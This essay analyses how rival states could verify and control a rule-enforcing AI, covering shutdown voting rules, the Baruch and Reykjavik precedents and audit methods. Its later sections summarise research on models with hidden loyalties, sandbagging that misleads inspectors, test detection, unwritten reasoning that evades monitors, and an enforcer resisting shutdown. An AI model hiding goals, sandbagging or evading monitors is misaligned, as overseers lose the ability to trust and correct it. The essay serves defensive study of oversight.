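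Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the switches in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder safeguard in case either side found a way to cheat the codes, the United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in one such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could send troops to take the other's data centres, whose staff would probably wreck the chips first.

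*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already described a harsher form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. Under Plan A, the parties agree on the means of sabotage beforehand and keep the targets away from their cities. A rule-enforcing AI could run in data centres of this kind, and rivals who found that it had been captured could stop sending the codes.

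Kokotajlo wants pressing the switch to badly hurt the country that presses it. As the economy came to depend on AI, a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it would not press the switch over a tariff.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheats. Under nuclear deterrence, that fear stops countries from attacking, but under Plan A it would stop them from punishing the cheat. A country that punished the cheat would have to destroy its chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and would have to expect to lose its own. Most of the physical economy would be destroyed with them. Kokotajlo accepts that countries might not act on a moderate risk, but thinks they would if they expected to be conquered.

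If he is right, a switch like this could protect rivals from a builder that used its AI to conquer them, but it would do little against one that cheated in small ways. No government would wreck most of its economy because an enforcer had decided a border dispute unfairly, even if it expected a hundred more such decisions.

The switch would also have to work quickly. Under Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while progress in software is held back. Davidson uses the group's estimate that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that deliberated for a few days could act too late, and a cheat might already have disabled the switch or copied its AI elsewhere.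 Davidson would rather limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that advances in algorithms can't be undone.

The switch could also suit one side better than the other. Under the plan, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But each country keeps a reserve that its rival cannot reach, about as large as its stock before the deal, and China's reserve is only a tenth the size of America's. If both sides pressed their switches, China would fall far behind again, so it would have less reason to press first.

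An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach this point. In one of the plan's scenes, the American and Chinese leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a new training method until China gives way. The critique adds that a country might press the switch for unrelated reasons, such as having an unstable leader or an economy that relied less on AI. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the alarm about a dangerous AI project would come from experts, who often disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited suggestions for a better one.

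### Who should be able to switch the enforcer off

An off switch that protects rivals from a captured enforcer also lets a rule-breaker disable an honest one. Suppose three countries, A, B and C, are involved, and A built the enforcer. B and C need to be able to stop it if A has captured it, but B must not be able to stop an honest enforcer while invading C. The table shows what happens when switching it off requires the agreement of one, two or all three countries.

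| Votes needed | A has captured the enforcer | The enforcer is honest and B is invading C |
|---|---|---|
| One | B or C can switch it off | B switches it off and the invasion continues |
| Two | B and C can switch it off together | B cannot switch it off alone |
| Three | A refuses, so it keeps running | B cannot switch it off alone |

Only the two-vote rule works in both cases, but it fails if two of the countries conspire. A and B could share a captured enforcer and outvote C, or switch off an honest one and invade C together. A country that wants to break the rules needs only one accomplice, which it might bribe or threaten.

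In general, suppose there are *n* parties, of whom *v* are violators, and switching off takes *k* votes. The violators must be too few to switch off an honest enforcer, and the others must be numerous enough to switch off a captured one:

*v* < *k* ≤ *n* − *v*

A value of *k* can satisfy this only if the honest parties outnumber the violators. With two parties and one violator, no value works. If one vote is enough to disable the enforcer, the violator can do it alone, and if it takes two, the violator can stop the other party from disabling a captured enforcer. The United States and China could not solve this by changing the number of votes required. They would need at least one more voter, and according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, neither is likely to let other countries break the tie.

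If *h* honest parties are also too frightened or unsure to act, *k* can be at most *n* − *v* − *h*. With one violator, a group of three countries needs both honest members to act, while a group of four can tolerate one hesitant member if two votes are enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three countries has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to disable an honest enforcer. Suppose also that B and C would each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that A had captured the enforcer and voting to stop it. If all these chances are independent, a one-vote rule gives a 14 per cent yearly risk of misuse and a 96 per cent chance of stopping a captured enforcer. A two-vote rule cuts the risk of misuse to 0.7 per cent, but it also cuts the chance of stopping a captured enforcer to 64 per cent. In practice B could warn C, which would raise the chance of stopping a captured enforcer,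 but countries could also conspire, which would raise the risk of misuse.

A technical detail can determine which rule applies. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that run as long as any one of several major states has signed their licence. All the states would have to refuse before a chip stopped working, which is meant to prevent a government from abusing its power over other people's chips. This amounts to the three-vote rule, and if the builder were one of the signatories, nobody else could stop a captured enforcer. Requiring two valid signatures out of three would produce the two-vote rule.

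The location of data centres can also change the votes. Davidson asks what would happen under Plan A if Europe caught up with the United States and China. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's computing power alone. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could conspire against it. The countries that host the data centres also gain a say, because they can seize or wreck what is on their soil. Kokotajlo thinks this would attract hosts, but expects difficult negotiations over who gets the power to destroy what.

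Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could prevent hesitation by detecting violations and bombing the data centres without waiting for human approval. But every country would then have to trust whoever built those systems, which is the problem the switch was supposed to solve.

Any switch must also keep working once the enforcer is in charge. An AI that can overrule every state could presumably guard its own power supply, so the switch would work only if the AI let people use it. If its specification required it to stop anyone from interfering with enforcement, it might treat a legitimate shutdown as an attack. The specification would therefore have to include the voting rule, and rivals would have to believe that the AI would obey it. They would also need enough forces to defend themselves after a shutdown, because the invader would still be there.

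### When the builder trains another AI

These devices are of little use if the builder can accept them all on its first enforcer and then replace it with a better one that lacks them.

Patell and Guest consider making the guarantee hereditary. Each AI would refuse to help develop a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee, including the same refusal. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have only about a 61 per cent chance of surviving fifty generations. Patell and Guest expect a hereditary guarantee to be even harder to achieve than control of a single AI, which nobody can yet do reliably. They also suggest that if the builder began to train an AI without the safeguards, automatic degradation could lock the builder's existing systems as punishment.

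Controlling chips would make secret training harder. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the plan's estimates that the United States and China could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. In the comments on a forum post by the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers might well discover an algorithm that could run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm. Each could secretly run many of these systems, so the deal would survive only if both were too afraid of losing control to try.

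If a guarantee passed reliably from one AI to the next, it would preserve the builder's mistakes along with its promises. Suppose the founders ban all machines that can copy themselves, for fear that they would spread out of control. A century later, a harmless kind might be the best way to clean a poisoned ocean, but no AI would help build it. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents, and a hereditary guarantee would weaken that ability by design.

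Aarne and Petrie propose a compromise in which every major state must sign each new set of rules for chips, and the rules expire after, say, three months. If the states cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the old rules, so no single state can halt the system. A rule-enforcing AI could likewise have one voting rule for shutting it down and another for changing its specification. If shutting it down took two votes out of three and rewriting it took all three, A could not keep a captured enforcer running, and B and C could not rewrite the rules against A. But any country that benefited from a mistake in the rules could veto its correction.

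Plan A postpones the choice. Alexander describes a later stage in which people, once very certain that their AI systems are aligned, give those systems the final say over a few dangerous powers. An AI might control the nuclear missiles, for example, and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human governments went on making policy. Plan A suggests that this might happen around 2040. Waiting that long would give rivals more time to study the AI while they could still resist it, but the deal would have to last until then. Alexander points out that the Iran deal barely survived two years, and that New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

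## Who becomes vulnerable first: the American offers of 1946 and 1986

Most of the devices in the last section protect nobody until they are in place. Somebody must first move data centres abroad, let foreign engineers into a chip factory or stand down an army. This creates a *sequencing problem*, in which two parties both prefer the final arrangement to the present one but may never reach it, because one would have to give up its protection before the arrangement works.

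Suppose two armed countries would each gain 20 once both had disarmed, but either could gain 100 by keeping its weapons after the other had given up all of its weapons. If one country disarms completely first, the other does better to stay armed. They can avoid this by disarming in ten equal rounds and taking turns within each round. A country that skips its turn then gains only 10 from being one round ahead and loses the 20 it was expecting, so it does better to carry on.

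This works only if every round is small. Suppose the last round is worth 60, perhaps because it includes the forts that guard the two capitals. The country that moves second in that round would cheat, so the other will refuse to move first. Both countries can see from the start that they will never collect the 20, so neither has a reason to begin.

The Soviet Union rejected two American offers concerning decisive military technologies. In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, and in 1986 it offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles.

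### Atomic plants on everyone's territory

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, how the world might control them. The committee had five consultants draft a plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and they included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

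The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could police a promise not to build bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Anyone else who ran such a plant, for any purpose, would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge the owner's motives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence.

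The Authority would have no army strong enough to defend its plants, so it would protect them by spreading them among many countries, in what the report called a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would notice and could take over similar plants on their own soil. The American delegate to the UN's atomic talks later estimated that a country might need twelve months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The other countries would therefore have some warning, and the country that broke the agreement would gain only a small head start.

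Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that before this change, while all the plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on secret bomb projects of their own. The rivals of a party that builds a rule-enforcing AI have much the same choice.

The report said less about how to put the plan into effect. It held that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. It left most of the order to negotiators, but insisted that the Authority begin with raw materials. The United States would explain some of the theory at the outset, more once the Authority existed, and how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee thought that the first disclosures might take a year off a capable country's five-year effort to build a bomb.

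The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The report assured its American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, their country would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." Soviet readers could see that such a collapse would leave their own country at a disadvantage.

### Two plans, each with the other side going first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto for the great powers. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once a system of control was working. He said a country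 "must have more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the 1946 American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. The United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, which the paper calls a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to disclose information about both its research and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue.

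Information about Soviet mines and laboratories had military value. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners struggled to find targets because they lacked intelligence. A survey of the mines and laboratories under the 1946 plan could have identified some targets. If the United States had then abandoned the plan, it would have kept both its bombs and the survey's findings.

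Baruch's quarrel with the Soviet Union over the veto drew more attention than the stages. Acheson and other critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required every country to destroy its stock within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had a stock to destroy, it would have disarmed long before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

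Some proposals would have loosened the order. An American plan of December 1945 would have let a later stage begin before an earlier one was complete, but Baruch's plan replaced it. The Soviet Union later offered to have the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. But this would not have made both sides equally safe, because workers can take a bomb apart in days, while surveyors might need years to be confident that a country as large as the Soviet Union had no hidden mine.

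The Commission adopted its report, based on Baruch's plan, on 30 December 1946. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That was enough to end the plan, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Whether either side wanted a deal

The failure would be better evidence about stages if both governments had been trying to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Acheson-Lilienthal report was sincere, but they conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope of agreement it once had and was negotiating for propaganda. They suggest several reasons for Baruch's changes, including that he wanted to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated and to be more than a messenger for someone else's report. The historian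 Shane Maddock takes the harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy.

Historians agree more about Stalin. Most of those Zaidi and Dafoe cite doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. He had committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

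Other researchers blame the offer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both explanations can be true, because a leader who wanted a bomb anyway had even less reason to accept a plan that would expose his mines first.

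Neither government could learn much about the other from the order of steps the other proposed. A sincere government that feared being cheated would ask the other side to go first, and so would a cynical one that hoped for a refusal.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a less expansionist Soviet Union, or two countries with equal nuclear and conventional forces. Equality would have helped because each side could then have given up the same thing at the same time. In 1946 the United States had bombs to offer and the Soviet Union had mainly information, such as maps, and nobody could say how many bombs that information was worth. A builder and a rival with no comparable AI would have the same difficulty agreeing on a fair exchange.

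### A shield for both sides

By 1986 each superpower had thousands of nuclear warheads, so each could match the other's cuts. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Gorbachev handed Reagan a sheet of figures on both arsenals and proposed cutting every category in half. He hoped this would end years of argument about limits on each kind of weapon. Reagan was interested, but objected that half of a larger force would still be larger than half of a smaller one.

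By the next afternoon they were close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and scrap the rest in another five. They failed to agree because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space.

Gorbachev feared that a country with missile defences could strike first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. Reagan replied that the United States had no such aim. He offered to sign a treaty immediately committing it to share the benefits of the defences as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled that after the Second World War the United States could have dictated to the whole world, but had offered to hand its bombs over to international control. That offer, the Baruch Plan, would have done little to reassure a Soviet leader who remembered it.

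Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006, *The Reykjavik File*). "I don't believe you're going to share it," he told Reagan, according to a newspaper account repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*.

The talks broke down over the word "laboratory". The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, and both leaders were willing to stay in it for ten more years, but they disagreed about which tests it allowed. Gorbachev wanted the new agreement to confine tests of space defences to the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan had deliberately left that limit out. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev promises to sign within two minutes if Reagan will give up tests in space, and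 Reagan asks whether Gorbachev will really turn down a historic agreement for one word.

The word mattered because a shield becomes more useful as the other side's missiles disappear. The Soviet Union had about 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. A shield that could stop 1,000 of them would at first have stopped only 11 per cent of a full Soviet attack. After the first five years, with 4,500 warheads left, it would have stopped 22 per cent, and near the end of the second five years it would have stopped them all. A shield too weak to matter in 1986 could therefore have decided a war in 1995. A ban on tests in space would have made such a shield less likely to be ready by then.

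Reagan thought the shield would be harmless by that time, because the United States would have no missiles left either. He compared it to keeping a gas mask after everyone had banned poison gas. This is a reasonable defence of the final arrangement, but it assumes that both sides really disarm. The shield would have made cheating much more valuable. If the United States had hidden a few hundred missiles and had the only working shield, it could have threatened the Soviet Union without fearing retaliation.

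Gorbachev may have been too cautious. Savranskaya and Blanton note that his own scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could cheaply defeat a shield, even if one could be made to work. But the deal would have taken away the extra warheads. By 30 October he was willing to allow tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space. It was too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and the American military opposed giving up ballistic missiles.

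### What would have made the offer believable

Reagan probably meant what he said. In the State Department's record of the last meeting, *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), he says of the defences, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it." But he had to leave office in January 1989, and neither country was to deploy defences before the end of 1996. A later president would have had to keep the promise, after the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

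Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer. The United States would then have been under pressure to deliver. They think the public in both countries and in Europe would have supported the deal, while American generals and officials would probably have fought it. A signed treaty would have made breaking the promise more embarrassing, but that is a small penalty for a country with the only shield.

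The complaint about milking machines suggests an easier test. The United States could have begun by selling the Soviet Union ordinary machinery it had been withholding. This would have required little sacrifice and removed an obvious reason for doubt, but it would not have proved much, because a dishonest government could have done the same just as easily.

Reagan made a better offer. In his account after the summit, preserved by the American history centre RRCHNM, he said the treaty would have let Soviet observers watch the tests of the missile shield. They could have reported how well it worked, but they would not have gained a shield of their own. If Soviet engineers had helped to build it, they could have taken the knowledge home, and no later president could have taken it back. The Pentagon would have had a strong reason to object, because people who know how a shield works also have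 a good idea of how to get through it.

The safest arrangement for both sides would have let each country keep its last missiles until both had a working shield. Each could have kept 1,000 warheads, for example, and neither could have switched on its shield early. The Soviet Union would not have needed to trust Reagan's successors to share the shield, because it would still have had its missiles if they refused. It would, however, have needed some way to check that the shield it received was as good as the American one and had no hidden weakness.

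At the last meeting Gorbachev gave a practical reason for wanting more even terms. If an agreement had a winner and a loser, he said, the loser would later take steps to undermine it.

### Why an AI is harder to hand over in stages

In both cases, the parties could make some concessions gradually but not others. A country can hand over bombs, plants and missiles one at a time, and stop if the other side stops. But a map of its uranium mines is useful to an enemy as soon as the enemy sees it. A missile shield may be nearly worthless for years, then become decisive as both sides give up their missiles.

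The Acheson-Lilienthal report came close to solving the problem for its final arrangement, in which a country would gain little by seizing a plant, but did not solve it for the transition. A plan for a rule-enforcing AI could have the same fault if its safeguards, however careful, started to work only after the rivals had disarmed.

An AI is also easy to copy, so a builder can hand it over and secretly keep a copy, whereas a country that hands over a bomb no longer has it. The "strategic balance" of atomic plants depended on everyone noticing a seizure, but a thief who copies an AI's weights may leave no trace. Predicting what an AI will do is also much harder for inspectors than counting missiles or weighing uranium.

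Copying could also help the rivals. A builder could send its AI to every major power in an afternoon, whereas building atomic plants on several continents would have taken years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* names Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) among those who have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. But a copy is little use to a rival without enough chips to run it, and handing out copies of a very powerful AI creates its own dangers.

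Another possibility is for the AI to start with a small job, such as enforcing only a ban on engineered viruses while every state keeps its army. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency was much weaker than the Authority Baruch proposed, but it was founded in 1957 and still exists.

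An AI strong enough to enforce every rule, though, could do so on its first day, even if its instructions gave it only a small job. The stages would therefore have to limit the AI's strength, for instance by limiting the number of chips it runs on. Even a small lead could be dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious plateau. A country may therefore be unsafe with a weaker AI than its enemy, even though it can be safe with fewer missiles.

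The faster the change, the fewer stages it can be divided into. If each stage takes six months to carry out and check, a ten-year plan like the one proposed at Reykjavik can have twenty. If an AI goes from easily stopped to unstoppable in a year, there is time for only two. Slowing the AI's growth would allow more, smaller stages.

At some point, however, the AI has to become stronger than everyone who might resist it, and a state planning to cheat would wait until then. The rivals could avoid giving the AI that much power by keeping enough combined strength to stop it. It could still enforce the rules against any one state, including its builder, but not against all the others at once.

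## What inspection of a finished enforcer can and cannot show

Before a rival gives up its means of resisting, it will want inspectors to examine the finished AI. They would have to confirm that the builder trained the AI on the published specification, that the AI has no hidden loyalty, that the builder has no second system that could overrule it, and that the AI they examined is the one that is running. A failure on any one of these points could let the builder cheat, so guarding the computers would achieve little if the AI on them secretly served the builder.

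### Checking what went into the training

The builder could show inspectors its training data, but it might also have used data it didn't show them. To rule this out, the inspectors could repeat the training and see whether they got the same weights. Training a large AI can occupy a whole data centre, however. Copies of the partly trained AI, called checkpoints, are saved at intervals, and to check even the stretch from one checkpoint to the next, the inspectors would have to take over the data centre and rerun that part of the training.

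Some newer methods divide the training among groups of computers that seldom exchange results, so inspectors might be able to repeat one group's share and compare the results. This works only if the same calculation gives exactly the same numbers every time, and engineers would have to design the training to ensure this.

A perfect match would show that this data produced this AI, but the inspectors would still have to work out what the AI had learned from it. For example, the builder could illustrate a fair rule about border disputes with thousands of worked cases that each look reasonable, but in which the side that resembles the builder usually wins.

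### Searching a model for a secret aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well inspectors can find a model's hidden aim (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Developers often train a language model using a second model that scores its answers, and the scores have quirks. One group of researchers trained a model to exploit these quirks, and then trained it not to admit doing so. For instance, when someone asked it for advice about a trip to Switzerland, it gave the odd suggestion of packing bottled water.

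Four teams then tried to discover the aim. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to the training data. But the fourth team also lacked the weights, so the result alone cannot show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

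A follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's inner workings were both key to solving it. A rival's inspectors would probably want access to the data and the inner workings, but a builder would be reluctant to give a competitor access to either.

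Testing for one hidden aim gives only a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into an open model in four ways, for a total of 56 test models. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

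It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best tool. On the models that were hardest to inspect, the average across all tools was only 22 per cent, and most tools did worse than conversation alone. Tools for examining a model's inner workings helped somewhat on the easiest models but slightly hurt on those best trained to keep secrets.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the enforcer has a hidden loyalty, and will accept the enforcer only if that chance is 10 per cent or less. Suppose also that its inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would find a hidden loyalty 58 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate to about 7 per cent, and it accepts the enforcer. If they would find one only 22 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 12 per cent, and the rival refuses.

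Real inspectors might do better than this investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the investigator was told there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours implanted this narrowly may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely.

The investigator sometimes had good evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. Checking a suspicion was much easier than coming up with the right one. This is mildly encouraging for rivals, because they already suspect that the enforcer favours its builder. They could give it 10,000 evenly balanced border disputes and count how often it ruled for the builder. That would normally be enough to tell an AI that rules for its builder 52 per cent of the time from one that does so 50 per cent.

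Rivals might not need the weights to run the border test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how well an inspector could estimate the difference in a model's treatment of two groups. In tests on 1,650 small models, asking more questions and using more computing power improved the estimate more than looking inside the model did. But the border test would find no bias if the enforcer favoured its builder only in real disputes.

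### When the other side misleads the inspectors

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and tried to mislead a second team of inspectors. In 160 working hours, the inspectors classified one model correctly. They accused all three harmless models and cleared one of the two that hid their abilities. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

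Five models are too few to measure how often inspectors make mistakes. False accusations could be as dangerous as missed betrayals, because rivals might attack an honest enforcer if inspectors wrongly reported that it was captured.

Inspection works much better when a model isn't trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to conceal it. A researcher helped by an automated auditor distinguished these three from two harmless models within two hours. The auditor alone caught only one of the three. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of test conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. Doing the same for an enforcer that made millions of decisions a day would be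 much harder.

A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that such detection might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

A rule-enforcing AI could tell unusually easily whether it was being tested, because it would not yet be in charge while the rivals still had their armies. Inspectors could feed it false news that everyone had disarmed, but an AI clever enough to govern the world might well recognize the deception. A concealed disposition can also survive screening designed to catch it.

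### What tools for looking inside cannot yet support

If inspectors fully understood how an AI worked, they would not have to rely on catching it misbehaving. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Anthropic's team long hoped to break a model down into understandable parts and describe how those parts combine to produce its behaviour.

In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved away from this goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model has proved hard to produce. Translating some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language is going better, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's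 team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The need for these tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so inspectors who read only its written reasoning will miss more. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

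Tools like these might find a hidden loyalty and help prove that it exists. Proving that an AI has none is much harder, because an inspector who could explain nine-tenths of what it does could still miss a loyalty hidden in the other tenth.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can cooperate without trust if each can read the other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Two players each hand over a program that will play a game for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Each player earns 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one program cooperates, its player gets nothing and the other player earns 5.

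If the programs could not read each other, each player would do better to exploit the other, and both would end up with 1. But suppose both players hand over a program that cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Each then earns 3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1, because the partner's program would stop cooperating. Cooperation is therefore stable even between selfish players who meet only once.

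The rule is brittle because one extra space in the text would end the cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that instead look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

A builder and a rival would have little trouble agreeing if they could read an enforcer in this way, but a trained AI has no short list of instructions that settles what it will do. It has billions of weights, and someone could read them all without learning how it would decide a border dispute. Two parties can easily check that they have identical copies of an AI, which is all that Tennenholtz's simplest program needs, but this would not show the rival whether the AI was fair.

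The theory also assumes that the program each player hands over is the one that plays. Inspectors of a real AI would have to check this.

### Watching a data centre through glass

A monitoring chip in the builder's computers could check which AI is running, but the two sides would have to agree on the chip. Despite decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted, because each feared that the other's spies would hide something in it. They had reason to worry. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the material it is made of, which adds no circuitry and which ordinary optical inspection would not reveal.

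Aarne and Petrie's paired processors are one answer. The *Glass Perimeter*, based on a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya, would let each side use only its own chips. It works roughly as follows:

1. Data enters and leaves the builder's data centre as light in optical fibres. A splitter, which is a passive piece of glass with no electronics, sends a copy to each side's computers.
2. The rival's computer turns each answer leaving the building into a *hash*, a short fingerprint that would change completely if anyone altered the answer but that reveals nothing about what it contains. The computer may send out only the hash, a serial number and a digital signature, and the builder checks these first.
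3. The rival chooses some answers to audit, at random or for any reason it likes.
4. In a sealed room inside the data centre, the builder supplies the original question and the AI's weights. Each side's computer repeats the calculation and compares the hash of the result with the one on record. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The rival would learn whether the AI it approved gave a given answer, and the builder would keep its secrets. The parts needed for this already exist, but engineers would still have to combine them at a reasonable cost.

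Repeating the calculation does not show whether the AI is fair, because a biased AI will give the same biased answer again and the hashes will match. The rival's computer can also examine the answer itself. This works well for a clear violation, such as instructions for making a virus, but much less well for a ruling that slightly favours one side.

### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose a fraction *f* of the AI's answers break the agreement. The chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5 per cent when *f* is 3/*n*. A rival who sees *n* clean checks can therefore be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than 3/*n* of the answers. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000, whatever the size of the data centre.

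This makes routine cheating very hard. If the builder devoted a tenth of the data centre's work to designing forbidden weapons, the first 50 checks would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including some of that work.

A captured enforcer might cheat much less often. If it breaks the rules in one decision out of a million, 300 checks have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including a violation. Checking 300 decisions every day for a year would raise the chance to about 10 per cent. Checking 10,000 a day would raise it to about 97 per cent, but a single order to seize a rival's capital could do all the damage long before the year ended.

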